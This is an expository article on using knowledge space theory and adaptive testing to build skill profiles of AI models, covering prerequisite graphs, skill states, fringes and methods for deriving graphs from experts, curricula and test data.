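# Knowledge space theory and adaptive testing as a design for AI capability evaluations

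## Skill profiles, adaptive tests and uneven AI abilities

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Most evaluations of language models ask a fixed list of questions and report the share the model answers correctly. Educational testing offers two alternatives. Knowledge space theory, a branch of mathematical psychology, describes a learner by the skills they have mastered and assumes that some skills are prerequisites for others. Computerised adaptive testing chooses each question based on the answers so far. Together they could give a detailed account of a model's abilities from few questions, because the tester would infer how the model would do on questions it wasn't asked. Whether those inferences are sound depends on how abilities are related in AI models, which may differ from how they are related in people.

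### What a benchmark score hides

An *item* is one test question or task, scored right or wrong. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of items and a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. The published result is usually an average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks, uses a single accuracy figure for the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. Question-by-question results would have been better, but they are not available for many benchmarks.

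Two models can get the same average score by solving different items. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A small model from the Phi-3 family got 3,253 items right (56.5 per cent), and a much larger DeepSeek model got 3,239 (56.2 per cent). Yet 2,158 items were solved by only one of the two, 1,086 by Phi and 1,072 by DeepSeek. Phi scored 92 per cent on questions about the correct order of adjectives, where DeepSeek scored 56, but only 21.6 per cent on geometric shapes, where DeepSeek scored 55.6. Luo and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, and both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

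Even an exact tie can conceal a good deal. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines copies of models that engineers have shrunk to make them cheaper to run. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons the copy had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in half of those 145 the two still differed on more than 7 per cent of the items. The most extreme case was a 198-item subject test on which the copy failed 34 items that the original had passed and passed 34 that the original had failed. (On so short a test, chance produces exact ties more easily.)

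Models with similar overall scores also differ by skill when the pairs are not picked for being striking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts the items of 54 benchmarks by subject and by the kind of skill they need, and compares 15 models on a sample of those items. Among pairs of models within five percentage points of each other overall, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, while the typical gap within a skill category was about 5 points. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because leads in opposite directions cancel in an overall score but not in an average of the gaps' sizes. That cancelling is also how an overall score loses information about where each model is stronger.

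A *skill profile* states, skill by skill, what a model can and cannot do, instead of giving a single overall figure. Developers can use one to see which abilities a round of training or compression has damaged. Safety evaluators want to know about particular abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, and an average is of little use to them when those abilities make up a small fraction of it. Buyers may have even more reason to want a profile. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, points out that users care about reliability on the task in front of them but usually see only signals of overall quality. Gans compares a model to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are unsafe. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends four-fifths of the crossing on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres.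 By the same reasoning, users run into a model's wide gaps more often than a simple average of the gaps suggests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) says that evaluation should explain where a system fails and anticipate where people can apply it successfully.

To turn a list of passed and failed items into a skill profile, a tester needs some theory of how answers arise, one that allows for lucky guesses and careless slips. On Web of Lies, a yes-or-no task about who is telling the truth, Luo and colleagues found one model that was right on all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "No". Another model had the reverse pattern. Their scores were similar, at 48.8 and 51.2 per cent, but they had no correct answers in common. The obvious explanation is that one model answered "Yes" to everything and the other answered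 "No", so it would be a mistake to credit them with complementary skills.

### A set of skills or a position on a scale

Doignon and Falmagne (1985) proposed to describe a person's knowledge of a field as the subset of its questions that the person is capable of solving. They called this subset a knowledge state; *skill state* is a plainer name for the same thing. A *knowledge space* is the collection of all the skill states that the theory allows in a field. The proposal grew out of dissatisfaction with standardised tests. The SAT, the American college admission test, gives scores from 200 to 800 in steps of ten, which makes 61 possible results, and Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, call such a classification far too coarse to be useful. Their own description of beginning algebra has as many as 650 kinds of problem and many millions of skill states.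 (They use the word "item" for a kind of problem. Most testers keep it for a single question.)

Adaptive testing, by contrast, usually rests on item response theory, a family of statistical models that place test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties on one scale. The chance of a correct answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty. An adaptive test typically starts with an item of medium difficulty, moves to harder items after a success and easier ones after a failure, and stops once it has estimated the test-taker's ability precisely enough. Researchers have applied the method to AI by treating language models as the test-takers. In the common versions of item response theory, as Luo and colleagues note, a language model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item.

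Unlike positions on a scale, two sets of skills can differ without either being higher, since each can contain a skill that the other lacks. Phi and DeepSeek have nearly equal totals on BIG-Bench Hard, so a simple ability scale would place them at almost the same point. It would then predict almost the same chance of success for both on a question about adjectives, where one scored 92 per cent and the other 56. A set of skills can record this difference, but identifying a model's set requires finding out far more than its position on a scale.

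### Why inference saves questions

Doignon and Falmagne report that 25 to 35 questions are enough to find out which of 650 kinds of algebra problem a person can solve. Asking ten questions on each kind would take 6,500 questions.

An adaptive test can use fewer questions because knowledge space theory excludes some sets of skills. Suppose a tester wants to know which of ten skills a learner has, and each question settles one skill without error. If the skills are unrelated, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible sets, and the tester has to ask about all ten. Fewer sets are possible if some skills are prerequisites for others, so that nobody has the later skill without the earlier one. Doignon and Falmagne give an example with ten kinds of algebra problem, including integer addition, plotting a point and solving word problems with systems of equations, in which only 34 of the 1,024 sets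 can occur. A right-or-wrong answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so five questions can distinguish at most 32 sets and six at most 64, which means that distinguishing all 34 takes at least six questions.

| How the ten skills are connected | Possible skill states | Minimum number of error-free questions |
|---|---|---|
| No prerequisites | 1,024 | 10 |
| Prerequisites as in Doignon and Falmagne's algebra example | 34 | 6 |
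| A single order, each skill requiring all the easier ones | 11 | 4 |

The bottom row is the strictest form of an ability scale. The learner's position in the order tells the tester exactly which items the learner has mastered, and the tester can find that position by repeated halving. Item response theory uses probabilities instead, but it also saves questions because a learner's position on a single scale predicts their answers to all the items.

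The arithmetic also fits assessments in real use. In a study of 210,102 assessments, Falmagne, Cosyn and colleagues put the typical number of feasible states for a school subject at around ten million. In principle, 24 error-free answers could distinguish that many states. The assessments took around 30 to 35 problems, which is not far above the minimum given that students make careless mistakes and lucky guesses.

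The tester can use each answer to infer how a student would do on other questions. A student who solves a quadratic equation gets *inferred credit* for adding integers, without facing a question on addition. If a student cannot add integers, the tester concludes that they cannot solve quadratic equations either and skips that question, which is called a *rule-out*. An ability scale supports weaker inferences of the same kind. Success on a hard item raises the predicted chance of success on all the others, and failure on an easy item lowers it.

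Excluding a skill state also means assuming that the test-taker is not in it. For algebra, these assumptions are well supported by assessment data from human students. Doignon and Falmagne describe building such structures as enormously demanding work that draws on huge stores of this data.

### The jagged frontier

The best-known reason to doubt such inferences for AI is the *jagged frontier*, a phrase from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023). They suggested that the boundary of what AI can do is irregular, so that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about as difficult. Gans credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a similar phrase, "jagged intelligence".

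The phrase comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, the most capable model at the time. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks that the researchers judged to be inside the frontier, all related to inventing and launching a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked about 25 per cent faster. The quality of their work was also higher, by more than 40 per cent according to the working paper and about 32 per cent according to the version published in a journal in 2026. The other consultants worked on a business case that the researchers had selected as outside the frontier. Solving it required reading a spreadsheet in light of hints in interview notes. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that 84.5 per cent of consultants without AI answered correctly,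 compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 who had also received a short introduction to prompting.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the shape of AI abilities than the fame of the phrase suggests, because it measured people working with GPT-4 and included only one task outside the frontier, which was chosen for that purpose. It is much better evidence that experienced professionals, on work close to their daily business, failed to notice when the model's output was wrong.

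Others have since reported this unevenness in the models themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, finds that leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle with some simpler-looking tasks, such as counting the objects in an image. By November 2026 the gap had narrowed but not closed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave current models tasks that people find easy. Several models failed when asked how many of the coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

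Jaggedness as people usually describe it is a more direct objection to ability scales than to knowledge spaces, though it is grounds for suspicion about both. An ability scale relies on a single order of difficulty, but an easier task need not be a prerequisite for a harder one. Counting mugs is easier for most people than proving a theorem, yet no step of the proof requires it. A model that proves the theorem and miscounts the mugs therefore departs from the scale's order without violating a prerequisite. A knowledge space is contradicted only by an *order violation*, in which the test-taker has a skill but lacks one of its supposed prerequisites.

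Dell'Acqua and colleagues described an uneven frontier across tasks that people see as similarly difficult. If AI models all shared a different order of difficulty, even one that seemed strange to people, a tester could learn it from earlier models and go on making inferences much as before.

### Validity, and skills that nobody tested

*Validity* is the degree to which a test result supports the claim based on it. For example, a high score on a reasoning benchmark is poor evidence of reasoning if a model can pass the items by recalling the answers. When Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, they found that only 53.4 per cent of the articles introducing them offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

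Inferring a skill takes more evidence than testing it directly. The evaluator has to show that the items measure the skill they test, and also that the tested and inferred skills go together in this kind of test-taker. Bean and colleagues mention a case where the connection is weak. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A language model's success on these problems would not predict its performance on larger numbers, which such models have struggled with. A teacher can usually assume that a successful AIME contestant could also multiply large numbers, given time and paper, but an evaluator needs separate evidence to assume this of a language model.

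Some of these mistakes are harder to discover than others. A buyer who trusts a wrongly inferred skill will probably discover the error when using the model. A safety evaluator who rules out a dangerous skill because the model failed an easier task may never run the test that would have revealed it. The design therefore depends on when an evaluator is justified in inferring an untested skill from a tested one.

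## Prerequisite graphs and the skill states they allow

An inference from one skill to another needs a rule that connects them, and each prerequisite is such a rule. An invented example, about questions on a table of yearly sales figures, is small enough to check by hand. It has five skills:

- a: whole-number arithmetic
- b: reading a table
- c: percentages (needs a)
- d: percentage change from a table (needs b and c)
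- e: growth over several rows (needs d)

### From a graph to a list of states

The *domain*, written Q, is the set of all the skills under study, here {a, b, c, d, e}. In a prerequisite relation on Q, skill q implies skill p, written p ≤ q, if anyone who has q also has p. The relation is transitive, so if d implies c and c implies a, then d implies a. A *prerequisite graph* therefore needs arrows only for the direct links, and the example has four: a → c, c → d, b → d and d → e. The relation is a *partial order* if no two different skills imply each other. It is called partial because some pairs can be unordered. In the example, a model may be able to read tables without doing arithmetic, or the reverse.

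A set of skills is an allowed skill state if it contains the prerequisites of everything in it. In symbols, a subset K of Q is a state if, for every q in K and every p ≤ q, p is also in K. The set {a, b, d} fails this test because d needs c. Of the 32 subsets of the five skills, only eight pass:

∅, {a}, {b}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, d, e}

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set, the state of a model that has none of the skills.

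In knowledge space theory, a skill doesn't have to make use of its prerequisites. *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces* (Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues, 1990) gives the example of a student who can name five of the nine judges of the US Supreme Court. That student can most likely name the vice president too, though neither fact depends on the other. The rule describes what people who know one thing tend to know as well. Some rules in school mathematics look similar. In the ten-problem algebra example from Doignon and Falmagne, every student who can add integers can also multiply a decimal by a whole number, fill in a missing number in a pair of equivalent fractions, or both. Adding integers uses neither skill. The rule presumably reflects the order in which schools teach these topics, and a language model has not learned them in that order.

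Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, argue that mathematical prerequisites should nevertheless apply to any reliable reasoner, because they come from mathematics and not from human psychology. They say that a model that fails at 3 + 3 but succeeds at 3 × 3 has probably memorised the product or matched a surface pattern. That is plausible, but their argument concerns how a model ought to get its answers. An evaluator who wants to skip the addition questions needs to know whether models that multiply can in fact add. If some models have memorised their multiplication tables and can't add, the evaluator will wrongly conclude that they can.

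### Three questions instead of five

Suppose again that each question settles one skill without error. A *bit* is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. Picking out one of 32 equally likely subsets takes five bits, since 32 = 2<sup>5</sup>, and picking out one of eight states takes three, since 8 = 2<sup>3</sup>.

In this example three questions are always enough. The tester starts with percentages (c), because exactly four of the eight states contain it:

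- If the model has c, the tester asks about d. A model that has d needs only a question on e. A model that lacks d needs only a question on b, which separates {a, c} from {a, b, c}.
- If the model lacks c, then it also lacks d and e. The tester asks about a and b, which are unrelated, so each needs its own question.

A model with all five skills answers questions on c, d and e, and we infer that it also has a and b. If a model has no skills, its failure on c rules out d and e.

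The choice of first question affects how many questions the test may need. Six of the eight states contain arithmetic (a), so a tester who starts there and sees a pass still has six possible states left. Two more yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four states.

### What was just learned and what can come next

Listing every skill in a state is impractical when a domain has hundreds of them. The theory offers a summary based on the state's edges. The *inner fringe* of a state K is the set of skills that the learner may have acquired last: removing any one of them leaves another allowed state. The *outer fringe* is the set of skills that can come next: adding any one of them gives another allowed state. If 𝒦 stands for the collection of all states, then

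inner fringe of K = {q in K : K \ {q} is in 𝒦}

outer fringe of K = {q in Q but not in K : K ∪ {q} is in 𝒦}

where K \ {q} means K without q, and K ∪ {q} means K with q added.

| State | Inner fringe | Outer fringe |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | a, b |
| {a} | a | b, c |
| {b} | b | a |
| {a, b} | a, b | c |
| {a, c} | c | b |
| {a, b, c} | b, c | d |
| {a, b, c, d} | d | e |
| {a, b, c, d, e} | e | none |

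No two rows have the same pair of fringes. Doignon and Falmagne state this as a general theorem for learning spaces, a class that includes every structure that comes from a partial order. An evaluator who already suspects a particular state can also check it quickly by testing only the skills in its fringes. For {a, c}, these are c and b. Success on c implies mastery of a, and failure on b rules out d and e.

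Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues (2021), in *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory*, describe the inner fringe as the high points of a student's competence and the outer fringe as what the student is ready to learn. They work on ALEKS, a commercial teaching program that is built on the theory and lets students choose their next topic from the outer fringe. For elementary school mathematics, Doignon and Falmagne report a median success rate of 93 per cent across more than 1.9 million attempts at topics chosen this way. This is good evidence that the program rarely offers students topics that are too hard for them, but it doesn't by itself show that they would have failed on topics outside the fringe.

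Although language models don't choose their next lesson, the outer fringe could interest an evaluator who follows successive versions of a model. If the current version is in state {a, b, c}, the graph implies that no later version will have e without d. One round of training may add both, so there may never be a version that has d without e.

### Knowledge spaces and learning spaces

A list of states does not have to come from a graph. The theory's most general object, a *knowledge structure*, is a domain Q together with any collection of its subsets that includes ∅ and Q. Most such collections make little sense as descriptions of learning, so the theory adds conditions.

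A knowledge structure is a *knowledge space* if it is closed under union, meaning that whenever K and L are states, so is K ∪ L, the set of skills found in either. In the example, {b} and {a, c} are states, and so is {a, b, c}. Falmagne and colleagues justify the condition by imagining a group of people who learn from one another for a long time. One of them might eventually know everything anyone in the group knew. They don't claim this will happen, only that the theory should include a state for that case. The condition is cautious in that it only adds states to the list.

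Closure under union is also useful in practice, because a short list of states can generate all the others. In the example, {a}, {b}, {a, c}, {a, b, c, d} and {a, b, c, d, e} are enough, since every other state is a union of some of these (∅ counts as the union of none). This list is only slightly shorter than the full list of states, but the difference can be very large in a domain with millions of states.

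A *learning space* satisfies two conditions, which Doignon and Falmagne call learning smoothness and learning consistency:

- Smoothness: if a learner's state K is part of a larger state L, the learner can get from K to L one skill at a time. In symbols, if K ⊂ L, there is a chain of states K = K<sub>0</sub> ⊂ K<sub>1</sub> ⊂ … ⊂ K<sub>n</sub> = L in which each state has exactly one more skill than the state before it.
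- Consistency: knowing more never prevents a learner from acquiring something new. In symbols, if K ⊂ L and K ∪ {q} is a state, then L ∪ {q} is a state.

Smoothness fails if two skills always appear together, because then no state contains just one of them. Falmagne and colleagues suggest treating problems that belong to the same states as a single unit, since no pattern of answers could distinguish them. Consistency would fail if acquiring one skill always made another unattainable. Training that happens to damage an old skill doesn't violate consistency, which requires only that it be possible to have both the old skill and the new one.

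Together the two conditions imply closure under union. For any two states K and L, smoothness means that a learner who starts with nothing can build up L one skill at a time. By consistency, a learner who already has K can add the same skills in the same order, skipping any already learned. This learner ends up with K ∪ L, so K ∪ L is also a state. Every learning space is therefore a knowledge space. Every partial order also produces a learning space, because a learner can always acquire the prerequisites first.

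### Several routes to one skill

The states that a partial order allows are also closed under intersection, a property that is harder to defend. If K and L are states, so is K ∩ L, the set of skills they share. This is because any skill in both K and L has all its prerequisites in both. A theorem that Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1937 gives the converse. Any collection of states that is closed under both union and intersection comes from a prerequisite relation of this kind, if we allow two skills to be prerequisites for each other.

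Closure under intersection gives each skill a single set of prerequisites, which are the other skills found in every state that contains it. Doignon and Falmagne write that the property makes no good pedagogical sense. *Learning Sequences* (Eppstein, 2008), an account of the algorithms behind ALEKS, objects that people may learn a concept by more than one route. Falmagne and colleagues call a single set of prerequisites "certainly absurd in general". They point out that a student who solves three linear equations in three unknowns may be using determinants, inverting a matrix, or adding and subtracting the equations. A correct solution shows that the student knows at least one of these methods, but not which.

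Knowledge spaces can represent this because they need not be closed under intersection. Each skill has one or more *clauses*, each a minimal state that contains the skill. Anyone who has the skill has everything in at least one of its clauses. This structure resembles the AND/OR graphs used in artificial intelligence, where a step may require all of several conditions or any one of them. In Doignon and Falmagne's algebra example, graphing a line from its equation has two clauses. Both include some basic arithmetic and plotting a point. One adds graphing integer functions, and the other adds multiplying two binomials and simplifying quotients with exponents.

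Alternative routes matter for AI models, which may reach an answer in a way the graph's designer did not expect. Suppose we add a sixth skill with no prerequisites, writing a short program (f). A model can now compute a percentage change from a table (d) if it can read the table (b) and can either work with percentages (c) or write a program that applies the standard formula (f). This AND/OR rule allows 20 of the 64 subsets. One of the new states is {b, d, f}, which describes a model that gets the answer by writing a program and can't do percentages, or even arithmetic, unaided. The states {a, b, c, d} and {b, d, f} share only {b, d}, which is not a state because it contains neither c nor f.

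A plain graph cannot express "c or f", so its author has two ways to approximate it:

| Rule for d | Allowed states | Error relative to "b and (c or f)" |
|---|---|---|
| Needs b and c | 16 | Excludes 4 states that can occur |
| Needs b and either c or f | 20 | None |
| Needs b only | 24 | Includes 4 states that cannot occur |

Keeping c as a requirement saves the most questions but is riskier. A tester would wrongly credit a model in state {b, d, f} with percentages and arithmetic because it has d. Requiring only b is safer but less efficient, because the tester has to allow for four states that no model is in. It also distorts the outer fringe, because a model that can only read tables would appear ready for d despite having neither of the skills that lead to it. Eppstein describes the same two problems in the 2006 version of ALEKS, which used plain partial orders: assessments were less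 efficient, and the program wrongly judged some students ready for a topic.

The correct rule also supports weaker inferences. Success on d used to give inferred credit for a, b and c, but now gives it only for b and at least one of c and f. Failure on c now rules out d only if the model also fails f. Sometimes the extra states require little additional testing. For a set of five arithmetic problems, Falmagne and colleagues first draw a plain graph that allows 10 of the 32 subsets. They then allow either long multiplication or multiplying fractions to lead to percentages and to decimal multiplication, which raises the number to 15. If answers are error-free, both versions need at least four questions to identify a skill state.

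Work on language models has so far tended to use plain prerequisite graphs. Cui and colleagues require every prerequisite of a skill, as do Steiner and Hochweber (2026) in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, which tests whether language models can name the outer fringe of a student's state. Steiner and Hochweber acknowledge that alternative prerequisites would need a richer structure. A plain graph is defensible for their purpose because the reference is a curriculum fixed in advance. It is a stronger assumption when the model is the test-taker, because a model that reaches a skill by an unlisted route will appear to lack a prerequisite that it didn't need.

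### How much the order saves

The number of allowed states depends far more on the arrows than on the number of skills: n unrelated skills allow 2<sup>n</sup> states, while a chain of n skills, each requiring the one before, allows only n + 1. Most real domains lie somewhere between. Two of the domains that Steiner and Hochweber take from Swiss secondary-school mathematics have seven tasks each, but one allows about twice as many states as the other:

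| Seven skills | Allowed states | Minimum number of error-free questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 128 | 7 |
| Linear modelling | 23 | 5 |
| Slope of a line | 11 | 4 |
| Chain | 8 | 3 |

The differences grow with the size of the domain. Cosyn and colleagues describe an ALEKS placement test for new college students that covers 314 topics. With error-free answers, the test would need 314 questions if the topics were unrelated and nine if they formed a chain. The actual structure has about 10<sup>23</sup> states, or roughly 2<sup>77</sup>, so a tester who halved the remaining states with every answer would still need 77 questions in the worst case.

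That is far more than the ten million states mentioned earlier as typical of a school subject, and telling them apart would take more questions than students will put up with. ALEKS stops after 30 questions, one of which is chosen at random and doesn't count towards the result. Twenty-nine right-or-wrong answers can separate at most 2<sup>29</sup> states, about 540 million, so the prerequisites alone cannot account for such a short test. The program also starts from probabilities based on earlier students' results, and it leaves an average of about 17 per cent of the topics in the placement test marked as uncertain. An evaluator who borrowed only the graph, without comparable data on earlier models, should not expect a full profile of a domain this size from 30 questions.

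In the five-skill example, the graph allows only eight of the 32 subsets of skills, so the model's answers need to supply three bits of information instead of five. This assumes that the other 24 subsets never occur. A model in one of them would still receive one of the eight allowed profiles, and that profile would be wrong. Adding a false prerequisite to the graph removes a state that some model may be in, while leaving out a true one means the test needs more questions.

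## Where a prerequisite graph comes from

Whether a prerequisite is true depends on what it claims. "A is a prerequisite of B" can be any of these:

- a *step claim*: solving B includes doing A
- a *learning-order claim*: people learn A before B
- an *observed implication*: every test-taker seen to do B can also do A

Knowledge space theory needs only the observed implication. It is also the only one of these that directly supports an inference about a language model, provided the test-takers observed were similar language models. Even then, if 50 independently built models can do B and all of them can also do A, the true rate of exceptions could be nearly 6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Real collections of models give weaker evidence because many of the models are variants of one another.

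A claim that students learn one skill before another is weak evidence about a language model, which has not been taught in that order. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes language models trained only on material from American schooling up to fifth grade. The models acquired skills in an order that did not match the curriculum.

Step claims can fail for language models, although they look safer. Steiner and Hochweber give the example of finding a line's equation from its graph, which involves identifying the slope and the intercept. A language model could produce the equation without being able to do either. It might remember the answer from a similar exercise, or pass some coordinates to a program that fits a line. If the question is multiple-choice, it could read two points off the graph and check which equation they satisfy.

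A model may also complete a step within a larger task but fail the same step as a separate question. The *LittleLearner* models did worse on decimal problems posed as pure arithmetic than on the corresponding word problems, although solving a word problem presumably includes doing the arithmetic. A comparison model trained on unfiltered text did about equally well on both. A claim that one skill is a step in another is a good reason to draw an arrow between them, but the evaluator still has to test the arrow on models.

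### Asking experts

Falmagne and colleagues begin by asking experienced teachers questions of one form: if a student has just failed problem p, is it practically certain that the student will also fail problem q? They tell the teacher to disregard careless errors and lucky guesses. A "yes" rules out every set of problems that contains q but not p as a possible skill state. They use this procedure, called QUERY, rather than asking teachers to list the possible states, since there may be thousands and the concept is hard to convey.

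In the example about sales tables, four such answers reduce the 32 subsets to the eight allowed states:

| The expert agrees that | Sets left |
|---|---|
| (no answers yet) | 32 |
| failing percentages (c) entails failing percentage change (d) | 24 |
| failing percentage change (d) entails failing growth over several rows (e) | 16 |
| failing arithmetic (a) entails failing percentages (c) | 10 |
| failing table reading (b) entails failing percentage change (d) | 8 |

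QUERY can infer many answers from earlier ones. For example, the first two answers in the table imply that failing c entails failing e, so QUERY never shows the expert that question.

Questions about single failures can only produce a plain graph, so QUERY then adds questions about several failures at once to find alternative routes. If writing a program (f) is an alternative to percentages, failing c or f alone does not entail failing d, but failing both does. Knowing this removes the four impossible states that remain if the graph requires only b for d.

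For m problems there are m(2<sup>m−1</sup> − 1) possible questions, which comes to more than 200 million for 24 problems, but most of them don't need to be asked. Falmagne and colleagues questioned an expert about 24 high school algebra problems. The expert answered 196 of the 552 questions about single failures, and those answers cut the number of possible sets from 16,777,216 to 949. Questions about combined failures then reduced it to 312. The expert spent about seven hours on the whole task.

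If an expert's first answer is a wrong "yes", it removes a quarter of all the sets, and QUERY then combines it with correct answers to infer further false prerequisites. In *A Practical Procedure to Build a Knowledge Structure*, Cosyn and Thiéry (2000) describe querying procedures as highly sensitive to an expert's mistakes. Falmagne and colleagues add that an expert may interpret "practically certain" differently from one day to the next, and that several experts will almost certainly produce different structures.

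Cosyn and Thiéry also warn that an expert's structure may differ greatly from the actual population's. This is the more serious problem for AI evaluation. Teachers answer from years of experience with students, but nobody has comparable experience with a model released last month. An evaluator who consults teachers will therefore get a prerequisite graph for students rather than for the model.

Their remedy is to start with the expert's graph and refine it with the results of assessments that use it. Doignon and Falmagne describe a version of this at ALEKS. Because experts are less reliable on questions about combined failures, the procedure takes those answers from students' records. It counts a "yes" if more than a chosen share of the students who failed both r and t also failed q. Doignon and Falmagne report that, for subjects with several hundred kinds of problem, questions about pairs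 of failures removed 99 per cent of the false states left by the single-failure questions. An evaluator with a few hundred models may find that only a handful failed both r and t.

### Curricula and task analysis

Curriculum standards offer a ready-made graph, since they list what students should learn in each grade and often which standard builds on which. They have two weaknesses as a source of prerequisites for language models. Their arrows mix step claims with learning-order claims, and test items may not measure what the standard describes. *LittleLearner* gives an example of this mismatch from the Common Core, the American standards for school mathematics. One standard requires students to divide using the standard algorithm, but the test scores only the final answer. Another requires fluent arithmetic, which is hard to assess in a model. In places, the models scored higher on a later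 standard than on an earlier one in the same chain of prerequisites.

Turning curriculum documents into a graph used to take a lot of expert labour. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) automated much of this work with eleven language-model agents, which extract concepts and skills from official documents and link prerequisites within chapters, between chapters and between grades. Model fees averaged $1.19 per chapter over 154 chapters. The system checks its lists of concepts and skills against a set of rules and against the textbook, but it does not apply these checks to the prerequisite links, which an adaptive test would depend on most heavily.

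In task analysis, an analyst lists the skills that each problem requires. If every skill needed for p is also needed for q, then p is a prerequisite of q. Falmagne and colleagues extend this to problems with several solutions by listing a separate set of skills for each method. These sets give the AND/OR structure directly, as long as the analyst has thought of every method, which is harder to do for a language model than for a student.

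Analysts also disagree about which skills a problem needs. Tamboli and colleagues describe a 2026 study by K. Fan and others that compared AI models' skill lists for a 20-item reading test with a validated expert list. The best model's agreement with the expert list was 0.63 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), higher than that of any of the four human raters. The other models did worse than the humans, and newer versions tested a year later scored lower still.

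### Learning the order from answers

A graph can also come from the answers of many test-takers, without any judgement about the content of the items. *Item tree analysis* looks for pairs in which hardly anyone solves the later item and fails the earlier one. Its inductive versions, which Ünlü and Sargin, in *DAKS*, implement in software, work in three stages:

1. For each ordered pair of items, count the test-takers who solved j but failed i. These are counterexamples to "j implies i".
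2. Build a series of candidate graphs, from strict to lenient. The strictest accepts only links without counterexamples, the next allows one counterexample per link, and so on. At each stage the procedure leaves out links that would make the relation intransitive.
3. For each candidate, calculate how many counterexamples each pair should have if that graph were true. Choose the graph with the smallest average squared difference between the expected and observed counts.

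Suppose there are n test-takers, p<sub>i</sub> is the share who solve item i, and γ is the rate at which slips and guesses produce counterexamples to true links. In the corrected version of the method, the expected number who solve j but fail i is:

| Relation in the candidate graph | Expected counterexamples to "j implies i" |
|---|---|
| j implies i | γp<sub>j</sub>n |
| Neither implies the other | (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)p<sub>j</sub>n |
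| Only i implies j | (p<sub>j</sub> − p<sub>i</sub> + γp<sub>i</sub>)n |

The middle row shows how many counterexamples chance would produce if the items were unrelated. This comparison is needed because a very easy item has few counterexamples whatever it is paired with. Suppose that, of 100 models, 95 solve A, 60 solve B and 57 solve both. Three models solve B without A, which is also the number expected if the items were unrelated, since 5 per cent of models fail A and 5 per cent of 60 is three. The low count is therefore not evidence that B implies A.

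These invented figures also show that an arrow can be reliable in one direction and unreliable in the other. Giving inferred credit for A to every model that solves B is right in 57 cases out of 60, but ruling out B for every model that fails A is wrong in three cases out of five. Item tree analysis measures a link's errors as a share of the models that solved the later item, here 5 per cent. The ALEKS rule is based on the share of models failing the earlier item that also failed the later one. Here that share is only 40 per cent, so the rule would reject the link at any reasonable threshold. An evaluator who plans to use an arrow for both purposes needs both figures.

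The choice of method can matter as much as the data. Ünlü and Sargin applied three versions of item tree analysis to the answers of 340 German students to five mathematics questions from PISA 2003, an international school survey. The original version found four links, which allow 14 skill states. The two corrected versions found nine links, which allow seven. In this second graph, the three easiest questions form a chain, and the two hardest each require all three. Ünlü and Sargin prefer the corrected versions, which did better in simulations, especially when slips and guesses were common. They also argue that the five questions most likely form a complete chain, with six states, although their own significance test favoured the seven-state graph.

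Item tree analysis produces only plain graphs. If some test-takers reach B by a route that doesn't need A, the method will either drop the arrow from A to B or treat those test-takers' answers as errors. Its results also apply only to the kind of test-taker in the data. A hundred lightly modified copies of one model would provide little more evidence than a single copy.

Adaptive tests also make a graph harder to learn because they leave most items unasked. *MCAR-IITA* adapts the method to incomplete data, but requires the answers to be "missing completely at random" (MCAR). Adaptive tests break this condition because they choose items according to earlier answers. An evaluator who wants to learn a graph should therefore give at least some models the full set of items.

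### Language models as authors of graphs

Language models might replace experts as a source of prerequisites, since they can write a plausible list for almost any skill. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, Le and Abel (2025) gave 13 models the names and descriptions of 3,196 skills from ESCO, a European classification of skills and occupations. They compared the prerequisites each model listed with those that ESCO's experts had defined. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.83 on a measure of textual similarity with a maximum of 1, and Le and Abel conclude that models can infer prerequisites to a significant extent.

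However, text similarity is a weak test of a prerequisite graph. In Le and Abel's illustration of the task, experts list linear algebra, probability theory, calculus and programming basics as prerequisites for machine learning. A model might answer with linear algebra, probability and statistics, coding fundamentals and data structures. The lists are worded similarly, but the model's list omits calculus and adds data structures, which in a prerequisite graph would be one missing arrow and one false one. Le and Abel also don't report a score for mismatched lists, so it is hard to tell how good a score of 0.83 is.

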